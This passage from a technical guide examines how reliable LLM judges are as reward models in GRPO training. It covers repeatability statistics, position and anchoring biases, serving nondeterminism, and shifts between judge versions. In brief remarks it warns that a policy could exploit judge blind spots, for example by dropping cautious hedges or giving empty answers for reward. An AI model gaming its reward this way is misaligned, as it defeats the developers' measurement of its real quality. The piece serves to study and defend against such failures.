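A developer who tests only one judge can't see this limit. Its tastes recur in every call and look like real differences between answers, so the repeated scores have a reliability of 0.60 + 0.25 = 0.85 instead of 0.60. For a single judge, the projection reduces to the Spearman–Brown formula, in which $\rho$ is the reliability of one score and $\rho_k$ that of an average of $k$ scores:

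$$\rho_k = \frac{k\rho}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

With five scores, it gives 0.97. That figure correctly measures how well another five scores from the same judge would reproduce the average, but we can infer little from it about the quality of the answers.

The invented components resemble published findings. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) reports that one or two factors usually accounted for most of the variance, most often the choice of judge, while temperature and additional repetitions mattered much less. It recommends a small pilot in which several plausible models all score the same items. Even with several judges, the pilot can overestimate reliability. If all of them favour headings, that shared preference counts towards $\sigma^2_a$, and averaging does not remove it.

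### What repeated calls have found

Studies that give a judge the same material several times have produced very different results. Haldar and Hockenmaier ran three open models three times each, with the same prompts and settings. On MT-Bench, where the judge picks the better of two conversations or declares a tie, alpha was 0.265 for Llama 3.1 70B, 0.507 for a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 and 0.563 for Qwen3-32B. Even Qwen3 gave the same verdict all three times in only 61.3% of cases. On the simpler task of deciding whether a summary was consistent with its source article, the three alphas were 0.33, 0.63 and 0.79. When rating summaries from 1 to 5, the distilled DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 were fairly repeatable on coherence but much less so on fluency.

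Turning off random sampling makes a judge more repeatable, but it didn't make these judges more accurate. On the summary-checking task, their balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on consistent summaries and their accuracy on inconsistent ones) was 0.2 to 0.7 percentage points lower without sampling than in an average sampled run, a difference too small to matter much. A majority vote over three sampled runs was 1.2 to 2.5 points better than a single run, and all three models improved.

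*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) used fewer questions and many more repetitions. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, each compared a pair of answers to each of 29 questions 50 times at the default temperature of 1. The answers were close in quality, with average ratings of 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts on a question differed from that question's most common verdict. These disagreements were concentrated in a minority of questions. The median rate per question was 4% for one judge and 6% for the other, but each judge had eight questions with rates above 20%.

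A majority vote of three calls matched the 50-call verdict about 90% of the time, but reaching 95% took 11 calls. On the 15 least stable questions, even 90% took 15 calls. Setting the temperature to zero cut the share of calls that disagreed with the majority to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. Yagubyan attributes the remaining disagreement to the serving software, but the study also randomized which answer came first, so some of the apparent noise may have been a consistent reaction to order. A judge that always chose the first answer would seem to change its verdict half the time, and GPT-4.1-mini did reach 50% on one question at temperature zero.

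The same judges also rated each answer separately, 50 times. The intraclass correlation (ICC) was 0.58 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.77 for GPT-4.1-mini, and 44.7% of the variance in ratings came from differences between repeated ratings of the same answer. By the Spearman–Brown formula, averaging three ratings would raise GPT-4o-mini's reliability to 0.80, and averaging five would raise it to 0.87.

*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026), a study of how narrow training can make a model behave badly in general, reports a far more consistent judge. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated the alignment of 100 sentence completions from 0 to 10, three times each at temperature zero. The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) was 0.977, and 94% of the completions received the same score each time.

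Part of the contrast comes from the use of different statistics. A flip rate of 14% and an alpha of 0.5 can describe the same judge, although the flip rate sounds much better. If every question had a 14% flip rate and each side won half the questions, two calls would agree on 76% of them, and alpha would be about 0.52. Yagubyan's judges may therefore have been no steadier than the two better judges in *Rating Roulette*.

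A larger part comes from the choice of answers. Schreiber and Goldstein picked about equal numbers of low, middling and high scorers, whereas Yagubyan picked pairs that were hard to separate. Yagubyan's repeated ratings of one answer had a variance of 0.36, which was almost half of the total because the answers differed so little. If the answers' true scores had a standard deviation of 3 points, the same noise would give an ICC of 9/(9 + 0.36), or 0.96. A wide spread can't explain why 94% of Haiku's scores were identical, though. Zero temperature probably helped, as did clear-cut cases, since 39% of its scores were at one end of the scale. Even at a temperature of 0.3, the scores moved by only 0.21 points on average, so the choice of model and task probably mattered too.

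Testing the judge on a narrow spread of answers is more relevant to training, because the eight answers in a GRPO group come from one policy answering one prompt and so tend to resemble each other more than the answers in a stratified sample do. A developer should include several answers per prompt in the test set and calculate reliability within each prompt's answers as well as across the whole set.

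Repeated calls to one judge with one prompt don't show how much the results depend on the choice of judge or the wording of the prompt. In Schreiber and Goldstein's second check, GPT-4.1-mini scored the same 100 completions as Haiku, using the same prompt. Alpha between the two judges was only 0.627, and their scores differed by an average of 2.27 points. GPT-4.1-mini gave a 0 or a 10 to 81% of the completions, about twice Haiku's share. Yagubyan's two judges preferred the same answer on only 22 of 29 questions, for a kappa of 0.51, and rewording the prompt without changing its meaning altered the majority verdict in 5 of 20 tests.

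### Coefficients that describe the answers

Some reliability coefficients need neither gold labels nor repeated calls, which makes them tempting for a developer with a large store of verdicts. One is the Kuder–Richardson coefficient, or KR-20, a measure of *internal consistency* for yes-or-no items. It is high when answers that meet one criterion also tend to meet the others:

$$\text{KR-20} = \frac{K}{K-1}\left(1 - \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{K} p_j(1-p_j)}{s^2}\right)$$

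Here $K$ is the number of criteria, $p_j$ is the share of answers that meet criterion $j$, and $s^2$ is the variance of the total scores, so the formula has no term for the judge.

Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, built 210 short answers to 15 science questions by inserting or omitting statements from a ten-item checklist, so the correct verdicts were known in advance. Claude Haiku 4.5 applied the checklists and returned usable verdicts for 180 answers. KR-20 was 0.522 on the judge's verdicts and 0.523 on the known correct verdicts. A developer who took 0.52 as the judge's reliability would have wrongly blamed the judge, because a perfect judge would have produced nearly the same value.

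The values were nearly identical partly by luck. Haiku, the judge, was wrong on 4.7% of verdicts, and random errors at that rate would have lowered KR-20 to about 0.47. But Haiku's errors tended to occur together in the same answers and questions, which raised KR-20 again. Zhu also simulated judges with the same error rate on sets of answers whose quality varied by different amounts, and KR-20 ranged from 0.01 to 0.68. When the answers also varied more, doubling the error rate from 10% to 20% left KR-20 almost unchanged (0.451 against 0.457).

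Measured against the gold labels, Haiku was lenient. It accepted 10.4% of the statements that were missing from an answer and rejected only 0.1% of those that were present. Five of the 130 checklist lines accounted for 25 of its 85 errors, so a developer can see which lines to rewrite.

Zhu tested two more label-free statistics, both intended for pass-or-fail decisions. The *dependability index* compares how far scores lie from the pass mark with how much they vary. *Livingston–Lewis accuracy* estimates how often a pass or fail agrees with the score the answer would get on a much larger pool of criteria. At a pass mark of five, the judge's decisions matched the gold labels for 92.8% of answers, but the index was 0.60 and the Livingston–Lewis figure was 0.81. Both were lower on error-free verdicts, at 0.54 and 0.78, so neither measures the judge's accuracy. The table below adapts Zhu's guide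 to choosing a statistic.

| Question | Suitable statistic | What it requires | Misleading substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often does the judge's pass or fail match the gold label? | Accuracy against gold labels | Gold labels | Dependability index or Livingston–Lewis accuracy |
| Where does the judge err, and in which direction? | False-accept and false-reject rates for each criterion | Gold labels | One reliability coefficient for the whole rubric |
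| Do the verdicts depend on how the instruction is worded? | Variance between wordings | Several wordings of the instruction | Agreement between repeated calls with one wording |
| Do the criteria rank answers consistently? | KR-20 | Neither | KR-20 presented as a property of the judge |
| Would an answer still pass with another sample of criteria? | Livingston–Lewis consistency and accuracy | Neither | Accuracy against gold labels |

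Zhu's evidence comes from one judge and an artificial task, in which checklist statements appeared word for word in the answers. The error rates might be quite different on ordinary answers. The argument about KR-20 follows from the formula, so it doesn't depend on these error rates.

*Item response theory* offers a more elaborate diagnosis. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, gave judges an original prompt and three trivially altered versions, with typing errors, extra line breaks or synonyms. They then fitted a graded response model, in which answer $j$ has an underlying quality $\theta_j$ that is the same under every version $p$ of the prompt:

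$$P(Y_{pj} \ge k \mid \theta_j) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\left(-\alpha_p(\theta_j - \beta_{pk})\right)}$$

The threshold $\beta_{pk}$ is the quality at which an answer has an even chance of scoring at least $k$, so a version that makes the judge stricter has higher thresholds. The parameter $\alpha_p$ describes how sharply the scores separate better answers from worse ones. The researchers use the fitted model to calculate how much the judge's behaviour varies between versions, and they accept a coefficient of variation below 0.1. GPT-4o-mini's coefficient was 0.04 for the relevance of summaries and 0.92 for their factual consistency, so a judge can be insensitive to wording on one criterion and very sensitive to it on another.

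Their second measure, *marginal reliability*, is the variance of the estimated qualities divided by the sum of that variance and the uncertainty of the estimates. Choi and colleagues treat a value below 0.7 as a sign that the model is unfit to judge. Zhu objects that the value also depends on how much the answers differ, and Choi and colleagues' results support this. When seven judges rated whether lines of dialogue were understandable, their marginal reliability ranged from 0.34 to 0.53. For coherence, the same judges reached 0.79 to 0.86 on the same dialogues. Understandability had only two possible scores, compared with three for coherence, and most of the dialogue may have been understandable. These explanations are more likely than all seven models being able to judge coherence but not understandability.

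### Judges that are reliable and wrong

Accuracy needs separate tests, because a judge can make the same mistake every time. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) tested four small open models as judges of paired answers. When the researchers repeated 100 comparisons in the same order, none of the judges changed a verdict. When they swapped the two answers, each judge changed between 19 and 47 of its 100 verdicts. Repeating the comparisons in the same order would not have revealed this position bias.

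A judge can also ignore irrelevant changes and still miss relevant ones. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, tested whether seven judges could tell when a scientific claim went further than its evidence. The researchers edited the claims. Some edits changed only the format, tone or word order, so the verdict should have stayed the same. Others widened the claim, for example by extending it to a larger population, or made it more confident by removing words such as "may". Three people decided which edits changed a claim's meaning, and the researchers dropped two kinds of edit on which the three disagreed too often.

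The judges kept their verdict after 94.5% of the harmless edits but changed it after only 31.9% of the meaningful ones. They changed it about 45% of the time when an edit strengthened a quantifier, such as replacing "some" with "all", and only 21% of the time when an edit removed a hedge. Part of the shortfall may come from the method, which used a cutoff to turn each judge's numerical score into a verdict, so a score could fall without changing the verdict. Even so, a policy trained by such a judge could drop its cautious wording while losing little reward.

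Existing test sets may not show when a judge relies on surface features such as length. In five public collections of preference labels, simple models that saw only such features reproduced 55% to 67% of the labels. A judge could agree with many of these labels for the wrong reasons, so the gold labels for a run should come from people who have read the answers and checked them against the rubric.

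A *null test* gives the judge a case with nothing to detect. In *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026) showed judges two identical answers and counted how often they preferred one. Dark current is the signal a light sensor produces in complete darkness. In the main experiment, two Qwen models each saw 102 duplicated answers under a neutral prompt and a strict one, and they never preferred a copy. With only 102 trials, the true rate of preferring a copy could still be as high as 2.9% at the 95% confidence level.

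A judge that declared every comparison a tie would also pass this test, so the researchers paired each answer with a worse one too. The two models chose the better answer 82% and 87% of the time under the neutral prompt, and 59% and 79% under the strict prompt. For the first model, the strict prompt cut wrong choices from 35 to 16 out of 204 but raised ties from 1 to 67. The reduction in errors may not be worth the extra ties in GRPO, where ties provide no signal.

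A judge with good overall accuracy can still be unreliable on one kind of task. A third Qwen model passed both tests on 485 further answers, choosing the better answer in about 80% of comparisons under the strict prompt. But on the part of the set that tested whether answers followed precise instructions, it chose the better answer in only 58 of 154 comparisons, or 38%. If the training prompts contained many precise instructions, the overall figure would overstate the judge's reliability.

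Judges should be tested separately on blank answers. In an earlier experiment by Usami and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B correctly called a tie on all 40 pairs of identical ordinary texts but named a winner in all 80 pairs of empty or blank ones. For a judge that applies a rubric to one answer at a time, an equivalent null test is to submit an empty answer and an off-topic one, and check that neither earns any points. Otherwise, the policy might learn to give empty answers for reward.

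### What to report before a run

A developer can do most of this testing for a fraction of the cost of training. In the example run, collecting 300 answers from the starting policy and having the judge apply all ten criteria five times takes 15,000 verdicts, about 0.3% of the total. The gold labels cost more, because experts have to make 3,000 decisions. The report on the judge should then contain:

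1. **The exact judge.** Besides the model version, rubric, sampling settings and serving software, Usami and colleagues list the template that formats the judge's input and the program that extracts the verdict. A change in any of these calls for a new test. The report should also give the share of outputs that yielded no usable verdict, since Zhu lost 30 of 210 answers this way.

2. **The acceptance rates for good and bad answers, separately for each criterion.** These need a margin of error and the number of answers behind them. If 150 of the 300 answers fail a criterion and the judge wrongly accepts 10% of them, the margin is about 5 percentage points either way. If only 15 fail, it is about 15 points, and the developer should look for more failures. Answers to the same prompt tend to share errors, so the calculation should treat each prompt as one unit, which usually widens the margin.

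3. **Repeatability under the settings of the run.** A test at temperature zero doesn't describe a judge that will run at temperature 1. The report should name the coefficient and give results for each criterion, both across all answers and among answers to the same prompt.

4. **Agreement with a second judge and across several wordings of the prompt.** This reveals the tastes that repeated calls can't. Zhu warns that three wordings are too few for a precise estimate.

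5. **The spread of the gold scores beside every reliability coefficient.** Where possible, Zhu recommends calculating the same coefficient on the gold labels, to show what a perfect judge would have obtained on those answers.

6. **The results of the null tests and of edits that should change a verdict.** The edits should match the rubric, such as deleting the sentence that meets a criterion, and a person should confirm that each one changes the correct verdict.

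The developer should keep the raw verdicts along with the summary, for answer-by-answer comparison during the run.

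## Changes in the judge: shared context, serving and new versions

Testing a judge before a run shows only how it behaves at that time. The same answer can pass at update 100 and fail at update 600, even if nobody has edited the rubric. The judge's behavior can change from one call to the next, gradually within a conversation, or when a provider releases a new model.

### The same call, seconds apart

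At temperature zero, a model always picks its most probable next token, so the same prompt should always produce the same verdict. In practice it sometimes doesn't, partly because computers round most numbers to a limited number of digits, which can make the result of a sum depend on the order of the additions. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) gives the example of adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰. The result is 0, because the 0.1 is lost to rounding, but doing the subtraction first gives 0.1. In another test, adding the same eight numbers in thousands of random orders produced 102 different totals.

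Rounding would be harmless if the hardware always added numbers in the same order. In language models, the order changes mostly with the size of the batch, the set of requests that a server processes together. To keep the chip busy, the software splits long sums differently for small and large batches. Batch size depends on how many other requests have just arrived, so two identical prompts can produce slightly different probabilities. Thinking Machines Lab argues that a common explanation, that the parallel processors in a graphics chip finish in a different order each time, is mostly wrong for language models. It shows that repeating one matrix multiplication 1,000 times gives exactly the same result every time.

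*LLM-42* (2026) describes how these differences spread through the model's layers and from one token to the next. They change the output only when the two most probable tokens are nearly tied, according to *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026). For a judge, those tokens might be "true" and "false" on a borderline criterion. If the judge writes a critique first, a different word early in the critique can also lead to a different verdict.

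The problem remains even if the judge is on private hardware, because the training run's own requests also arrive in batches of varying size. Thinking Machines Lab's remedy is software that adds numbers in the same order at every batch size, but it is somewhat slower.

*Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) measured how often verdicts change, or the flip rate, with a fixed model version and a temperature of zero. Four judges on one Google cloud platform each repeated the same comparisons ten times. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 user prompts, the flip rate was 0.13% for Claude Haiku 4.5, 4.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and between 5% and 10% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Reversing the order of the two answers barely affected the flip rate in a pilot (2.86% against 2.89%), so position bias is an unlikely explanation. Ayyagari suspects batching and related features of cloud serving but didn't isolate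 the cause.

Gemini's flips were concentrated in a few comparisons. The flip rate was about 40% among comparisons where its verdict ever changed, which implies that these made up roughly one comparison in eight. Most of this variation averaged out over a whole benchmark, and Gemini picked the same top models in all ten runs. With the Sonnet judges, the top three or top five differed between two runs of the same judge about half the time. Averaging helps less within a single GRPO update, where the judge has to distinguish between eight answers from one policy and close calls are probably common.

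Repeated calls can still be useful at temperature zero. In *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026), combining eight calls raised a judge's accuracy from 72.5% to 77.1%, so the calls must sometimes have returned different scores.

### Earlier answers in the same context

A developer can save tokens by having the judge score many answers in one conversation, so that it reads the instructions only once. Each verdict then becomes part of the context when the judge scores the next answer.

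*AMEL* (Temkit, 2026) tested the effect of this history on 12 models with 84,088 calls. The models gave yes-or-no verdicts on code, forum comments and meals, either in a fresh conversation or after 5 to 50 earlier items. The earlier verdicts were 90% "yes", 90% "no" or evenly split. In 15.3% of the combinations of model, item and history, the most common verdict differed from the one in a fresh conversation. Each combination had only ten calls, so some of these changes are due to chance. The effect was about twice as large on items where the model was already unsure, and five earlier items had about as much influence as fifty.

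Temkit's own figures suggest that any history made the models more lenient on average, and that a history of mostly "no" verdicts had the largest effect. The study nevertheless concludes that history pushes verdicts towards "no". Its bias score for a mostly-"no" history is the change in the share of "no" verdicts, and the average was −0.113, so "no" became less common. By the same formulas, "no" also became less common after an even history, by 10 percentage points, and "yes" became more common after a mostly-"yes" history, by 5 points. The worked examples fit this reading. In a fresh conversation, GPT-4.1 Nano rejected each of five dismissive or inflammatory comments ten times out of ten, but after a history of mostly rejections, it accepted each of them ten times out of ten.

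In a further experiment, three models judged 21 items in one conversation, with their own earlier verdicts as the history. When the good items came first and the bad ones last, the share of "no" verdicts rose from 7% to 100%. When good and bad items alternated, there was no such rise. Temkit acknowledges that even a judge with no memory would reject more items towards the end of a sorted list, so the items alone might explain the trend. On average, verdicts in the sorted order didn't differ significantly from those in fresh conversations, but verdicts in the alternating order did, so alternating the items isn't clearly a remedy for the influence of earlier verdicts.

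Random ordering gives cleaner evidence that a judge's previous verdict affects its next one. In *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges*, Li and Ding (2026) had three judges each assess the same 30 research proposals in 200 random orders, with all 30 in one context. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 73.0% of proposals straight after a rejection and 66.6% straight after an acceptance. GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 showed the same tendency.

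Part of Gemini's 6.4-point gap would appear even with a judge that ignored its earlier verdicts. After a rejection, one of the weaker proposals is out of the pool, so the other 29 are slightly better on average. This can explain at most 1/29, or 3.4 points. Li and Ding also fitted a model that accounts for the quality of each proposal:

$$P(\text{accept}) = \sigma\left(\theta_v + \beta\, y_{\text{previous}} + \gamma\, f + u_t\right)$$

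Here $\sigma$ converts any number into a probability, $\theta_v$ is the quality of proposal $v$, and $y_{\text{previous}}$ is 1 if the judge accepted the previous proposal. $f$ is 1 for the first proposal in a batch, and $u_t$ is the judge's leniency in batch $t$. The estimate of $\beta$ was negative for all three judges, so each was stricter after an acceptance. For GPT-5.4-mini and Haiku, Li and Ding extended the model to include the last three verdicts. On 100 new batches, the models' 95% prediction intervals covered 34 of 36 observed acceptance probabilities.

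Leniency also varied from batch to batch, and this affected decisions more than the previous verdict did. If a proposal had a 50% chance of acceptance in an average batch, its chance with GPT-5.4-mini would be 25% in a batch one standard deviation stricter and 75% in a batch one standard deviation more lenient. For the other two judges, the figures would be about 34% and 66%.

If a developer must use shared contexts, these results favour keeping all eight answers to a prompt together. A strict batch then lowers the whole group's scores, and most of the effect disappears when GRPO subtracts the mean. Splitting the group between batches would turn differences in strictness into differences in reward. The order within the group should still be random, so that no position has a consistent advantage. A Williams square, which Li and Ding recommend for picking the best item, arranges eight answers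 in eight orders so that each answer occupies every position once and directly follows every other answer once. But scoring each group eight times would use up the savings from sharing a context.

The effect of the previous verdict can also look like judge drift. As the policy improves, the judge grades more of its answers right after accepting another, so it becomes slightly stricter even though its model and rubric are the same.

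A judge shown an earlier score for the same answer tends to give a score closer to it. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) had eight judges rate 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. In one condition, the prompt described the text as a revision and included an attempt number and an earlier score, which the researchers had picked at random from below the pass mark. Of 192,000 calls, 185,271 returned a valid score.

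Seven of the eight judges gave lower ratings in this condition than without the extra information. Claude Sonnet 4.5's ratings fell by 0.71 points and its acceptance rate by 22 percentage points, while GPT-4.1's fell by 0.41 points and 14 percentage points. Llama 3.1 8B showed no clear change. The presence of a low score seemed to matter more than its exact value, at least for GPT-4.1. A warning to disregard the information didn't reduce the overall effect in the case tested, and neither did asking for step-by-step reasoning. The condition also added a revision label and an attempt number, so the full drop can't be attributed to the score alone. The experiment doesn't show whether a high earlier score would raise ratings.

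Anchoring on earlier scores matters when the policy revises an answer and the judge scores it again. An earlier low score may be relevant if the revision is minor, but a policy that has fixed the problem should get full credit. Judging each answer in a fresh context, without earlier scores, avoids both anchoring and the effects of neighbouring answers.

### New versions of the judge

A new version can change scores far more than serving noise does. The most thorough evidence comes from *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), which set out its hypotheses and analysis before the data were collected. Twelve judges from four providers scored 977 Portuguese practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national school-leaving exam, three times each. Eleven also scored 1,400 English essays. Including follow-up tests, the study used 110,571 calls and cost about $460.

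On ENEM's scale of 0 to 1,000, the most lenient judge, Llama 3.3 70B, averaged 30 points above the human scores, and the most severe, Claude Sonnet 4.6, averaged 189 below. This 219-point spread did not show up in the judges' correlations with the human scores, which all fell between 0.47 and 0.56. On the English essays, the gap between the most lenient and most severe judge was 15% to 33% of the scale, while two trained human raters differed by about 1%. Some of that difference is expected when comparing 11 judges with two people, but the standard deviation between judges was still 8 to 15 times the human figure.

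The panel included five pairs of older and newer models. The table shows the change in average score on the Portuguese essays and the change in agreement with human scores, measured by quadratically weighted kappa, with a 90% interval.

| Change of model | Change in average score | Change in agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 | +0.025 to +0.059 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 | −0.128 to −0.090 |
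| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 | −0.021 to −0.001 |
| Amazon Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 | +0.122 to +0.172 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 | −0.013 to +0.030 |

All five shifts in severity were larger than chance would explain, even after correction for testing several pairs. The shifts had no common direction, as Sonnet became more lenient in one version and much stricter in the next. The drop of 133 points amounts to two-thirds of a scoring step on each of the exam's five sub-scores. Because Sunkavalli used a hosted service, changes in the serving software could account for part of the shifts.

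A uniform drop of 0.13 in the judge's scores between two updates wouldn't affect GRPO's advantages. But if the provider switched models in the middle of an update, the old version might score some answers in a group and the new version might score the rest. An answer that met eight of ten criteria could then get 0.67 from the new judge and rank below an answer that met seven and got 0.70 from the old one.

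A version change can also alter the gaps between answers. On the Portuguese essays, the judges scored the weakest fifth above the human marks and the strongest fifth far below them. Part of that pattern arises because some of the highest human marks were too generous. To allow for this, Sunkavalli grouped the English essays by one human's marks and compared the judges with a second human. All 11 judges still compressed the scale on two of the four essay sets, but one set showed no compression and the pattern reversed on the other. Subtracting a constant from a judge's scores won't correct an error that depends on the quality of the answer.

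#### The audit's null results

Agreement with humans clearly changed in four of the five pairs, contrary to Sunkavalli's prediction of "silent drift", in which severity would change while agreement stayed the same. A developer who tracked only agreement would have noticed most of the changes in severity, but not their direction or size.

A second prediction was that correcting for severity would change which judges agreed best with the human scores. The correction produced no reversal larger than chance, but the test could detect only large reversals, so severity may still affect the choice of judge in closer cases. Averaging repeated scores also failed to make the judges as accurate as a second trained human on three of the four English essay sets.

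Halo is the tendency of one overall impression to influence all the sub-scores. The study's first analysis suggested that the judges showed more halo than trained humans, but it compared Portuguese sub-scores from the judges with English ones from people. When both scored the same English essays, no judge showed more halo than the more affected of the two human raters. Sunkavalli considers the question open because the second analysis was not part of the original plan. The evidence is better for scoring each dimension in a separate call to reduce halo, which cut the median halo correlation from 0.31 to 0.16 across six cheap judges and improved five of the six.

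#### Twenty essays as a monitor

A small set of fixed essays was enough to reveal most version changes. Sunkavalli simulated a monitor that has both versions score the same 20 essays and uses a paired t-test to check whether the average difference is zero. It detected each of the four largest shifts at least 86% of the time, with false alarms in about 5% of cases. Detecting the 19-point change in Opus required about 100 essays. If the differences between two versions' scores have a standard deviation of 50 points, the standard error of the average difference is 11 points with 20 essays and 5 with 100, so only the larger set can reliably distinguish a 19-point shift from zero.

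The same approach can separate a new judge's severity from real change in the answers. Replacing Sonnet 4.5 with 4.6 would make a class appear to decline by 133 points even if the essays had not changed. Calibrating each version on 100 human-scored essays removed this false decline on average, but a single calibration could still be off by about 13 points in either direction.

Access to the old version may end with little warning. During the audit, the provider withdrew Sonnet 4 from accounts like Sunkavalli's. Ayyagari also lost access to an older Gemini model before the planned comparison. A developer who wants to compare both versions on the same answers should save the old judge's scores while that judge is still available, or use a model with downloadable weights.

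#### Changes that an average can hide

Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, did use downloadable models, so the weights of each version were fixed. They tested the common belief that newer judges are harsher by comparing old and new versions of Qwen, Gemma and Mistral on machine learning research proposals. They describe a judge of version $v$ as a function that combines its assessments of several criteria into one score:

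$$s_v(x) = g_v\left(w_v^\top z(x) + b_v\right)$$

For a proposal $x$, $z(x)$ contains the assessments, $w_v$ contains their weights, and $b_v$ is an offset. The function $g_v$ converts the result to the scoring scale. A new version of the judge can change any of these parts, and each change has a different remedy.

| What changes | Effect on scores | Main example | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|---|
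| Offset, $b_v$ | All shift, mostly in the same order | Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | Calibrate on fixed examples |
| Weights, $w_v$ | Some answers trade places | Gemma 3 to 4 | Rescore the answers |
| Scale, $g_v$ | Many answers get the same score | Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | Don't use the new judge |

Qwen became more lenient by about a third of a standard deviation. Gemma was stricter on a small set of test proposals, but the average difference was much smaller in the wider pool and could have been zero. Individual scores still changed a lot, because the new Gemma was stricter on weak proposals and more lenient on strong ones. That alone might only have spread the scores out, but the ranking also changed. Switching to the new version replaced 39% of the proposals in the top 30%, which was 35 percentage points more than rescoring with the same version did.

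Mistral gave 93% of the proposals the same score. It still wrote specific comments about each one, and its lists of defects separated good proposals from flawed ones, so the failure was in turning that assessment into a number. Rewording the prompt partly fixed the problem, which didn't occur when the judge reviewed code. If a training judge had a 93% chance of giving each answer the same score, independently of the others, then 56% of groups of eight (0.93⁸) would have identical scores and provide no training signal for GRPO.

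Zhang and Yang gave both versions of Qwen and of Gemma the same facts about each proposal, to test whether the gap between versions came from what each model knew about the subject. The gap barely narrowed. In two later comparisons through commercial services, GPT-5.5 was stricter than GPT-5.4 by 0.45 standard deviations on the test proposals, and DeepSeek's pro model was more lenient than its flash model by 0.42.

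The third study, *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026), measured the accuracy of four releases from the Chinese developer MiniMax and four sizes of Qwen3 on four sets of human-labelled examples. On the three sets of paired answers, accuracy did not change significantly between any two consecutive MiniMax releases, and the largest difference was 2.2 percentage points. Among the Qwen3 models, accuracy improved reliably only between 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, on two of the sets. The newest MiniMax model still changed 14.7% of its verdicts on one set when the order of the answers was reversed.

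A judge's accuracy on pairs can stay stable despite the large shifts in severity that Sunkavalli reports, because those shifts need not change which answer it prefers. According to all three studies, a version number doesn't predict how a judge will change, the change depends on the material being scored, and one summary figure isn't enough to approve a replacement. A developer needs to compare both versions on answers from the actual run, checking their average scores, their rankings within each group, and how often answers tie.

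### Judges that train alongside the policy

Some training methods change the judge on purpose. *Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026), from Tsinghua University and the technology company Tencent, describes one. A *generator* reads a prompt and a group of answers from the current policy, then writes a rubric of yes-or-no criteria with weights from 1 to 5. A *verifier* applies the rubric to every answer. Training alternates between two steps. First, the policy stays fixed while the generator learns to write better criteria for the policy's answers. Then the generator stays fixed while the policy trains on the resulting scores. The verifier's parameters never change, but each group of answers gets its own rubric.

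The generator earns a reward for criteria that separate the answers:

$$R_{\text{disc}} = \frac{\sum_m w_m\, \bar{v}_m(1-\bar{v}_m)}{\sum_m w_m}$$

Here $w_m$ is the weight of criterion $m$, and $\bar{v}_m$ is the share of answers that meet it. A criterion that all eight answers meet contributes nothing. Before weighting, one that seven meet contributes 0.11, and one that four meet contributes 0.25, the maximum.

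This reward has no sense of direction. If the verifier reversed every verdict, $R_{\text{disc}}$ would be the same, but the worst answer would now score highest. The generator could also earn reward for trivial distinctions, such as whether an answer uses bullet points. The researchers therefore added an *anchor term*, based on a dataset with seven ranked answers for each prompt. The generator writes its criteria after seeing only the policy's answers, and the verifier applies those criteria to the seven ranked answers:

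$$R_{\text{anchor}} = \sum_{i<j} \frac{\log \sigma(S_i - S_j)}{(j-i)\,2^{\,i-1}}$$

$S_i$ is the score of the answer in place $i$. The term is higher when better-ranked answers score higher, and it gives the most weight to comparisons between answers ranked close together near the top. The comparison between first and second place has a weight of 1, the one between first and seventh has 1/6, and the one between sixth and seventh has 1/32.

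On six tests of judging, the generator averaged 58.1 with both rewards, 56.9 without the anchor term and 52.7 without the separation reward. Removing the anchor lowered the average only slightly, which suggests that the starting model could already identify fairly well which differences mattered. The anchor may still be needed in a longer run, where errors of direction could build up.

The argument for changing the judge during training is that the policy learns from differences between scores. If the policy shifts a little probability from answer $j$ to answer $i$, its expected score rises in proportion to the gap between their scores. As the policy improves, more of its answers meet every criterion in a fixed rubric, the gaps close, and the judge stops providing a useful signal. New criteria can reveal the differences that remain. GRPO compares answers only within a group, so it doesn't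 need the same rubric for every group or update.

The experiments give this argument some support. After one round of training, the researchers continued with either the old generator or one updated on the policy's new answers. The updated generator produced larger gains on all four writing and conversation benchmarks. In the main comparison, an 8-billion-parameter policy trained with DynamicRubric had a 67.1% win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general instructions, compared with 58.5% when trained with fixed rubrics from a 235-billion-parameter model. Two rounds of training is a short test, though, and the main comparison also changed the size and training of the model that wrote the rubrics.

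The objection is that scores from different points in training are no longer on the same scale. A reward of 0.7 at update 600 may reflect harder criteria than a reward of 0.7 at update 100, and the training chart doesn't show the difference. The separation reward makes this worse because it is highest when half the answers meet each criterion, which pulls the average score towards 0.5 however good the answers become. The reward could therefore stay flat or fall whether the policy is improving or getting worse.

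The anchor term doesn't restore the scale, because it rewards the correct order of the seven ranked answers and wouldn't change if all their scores rose by the same amount. It is also part of the generator's training, so good performance on those answers is weak evidence about new ones. The researchers measured progress with outside judges, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GPT-4.1. A developer who trains with a judge that changes during training also needs a separate, fixed judge to score the policy at intervals, and a set of ranked answers that the generator never trains on.

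## When the judge stays fixed and the answers change

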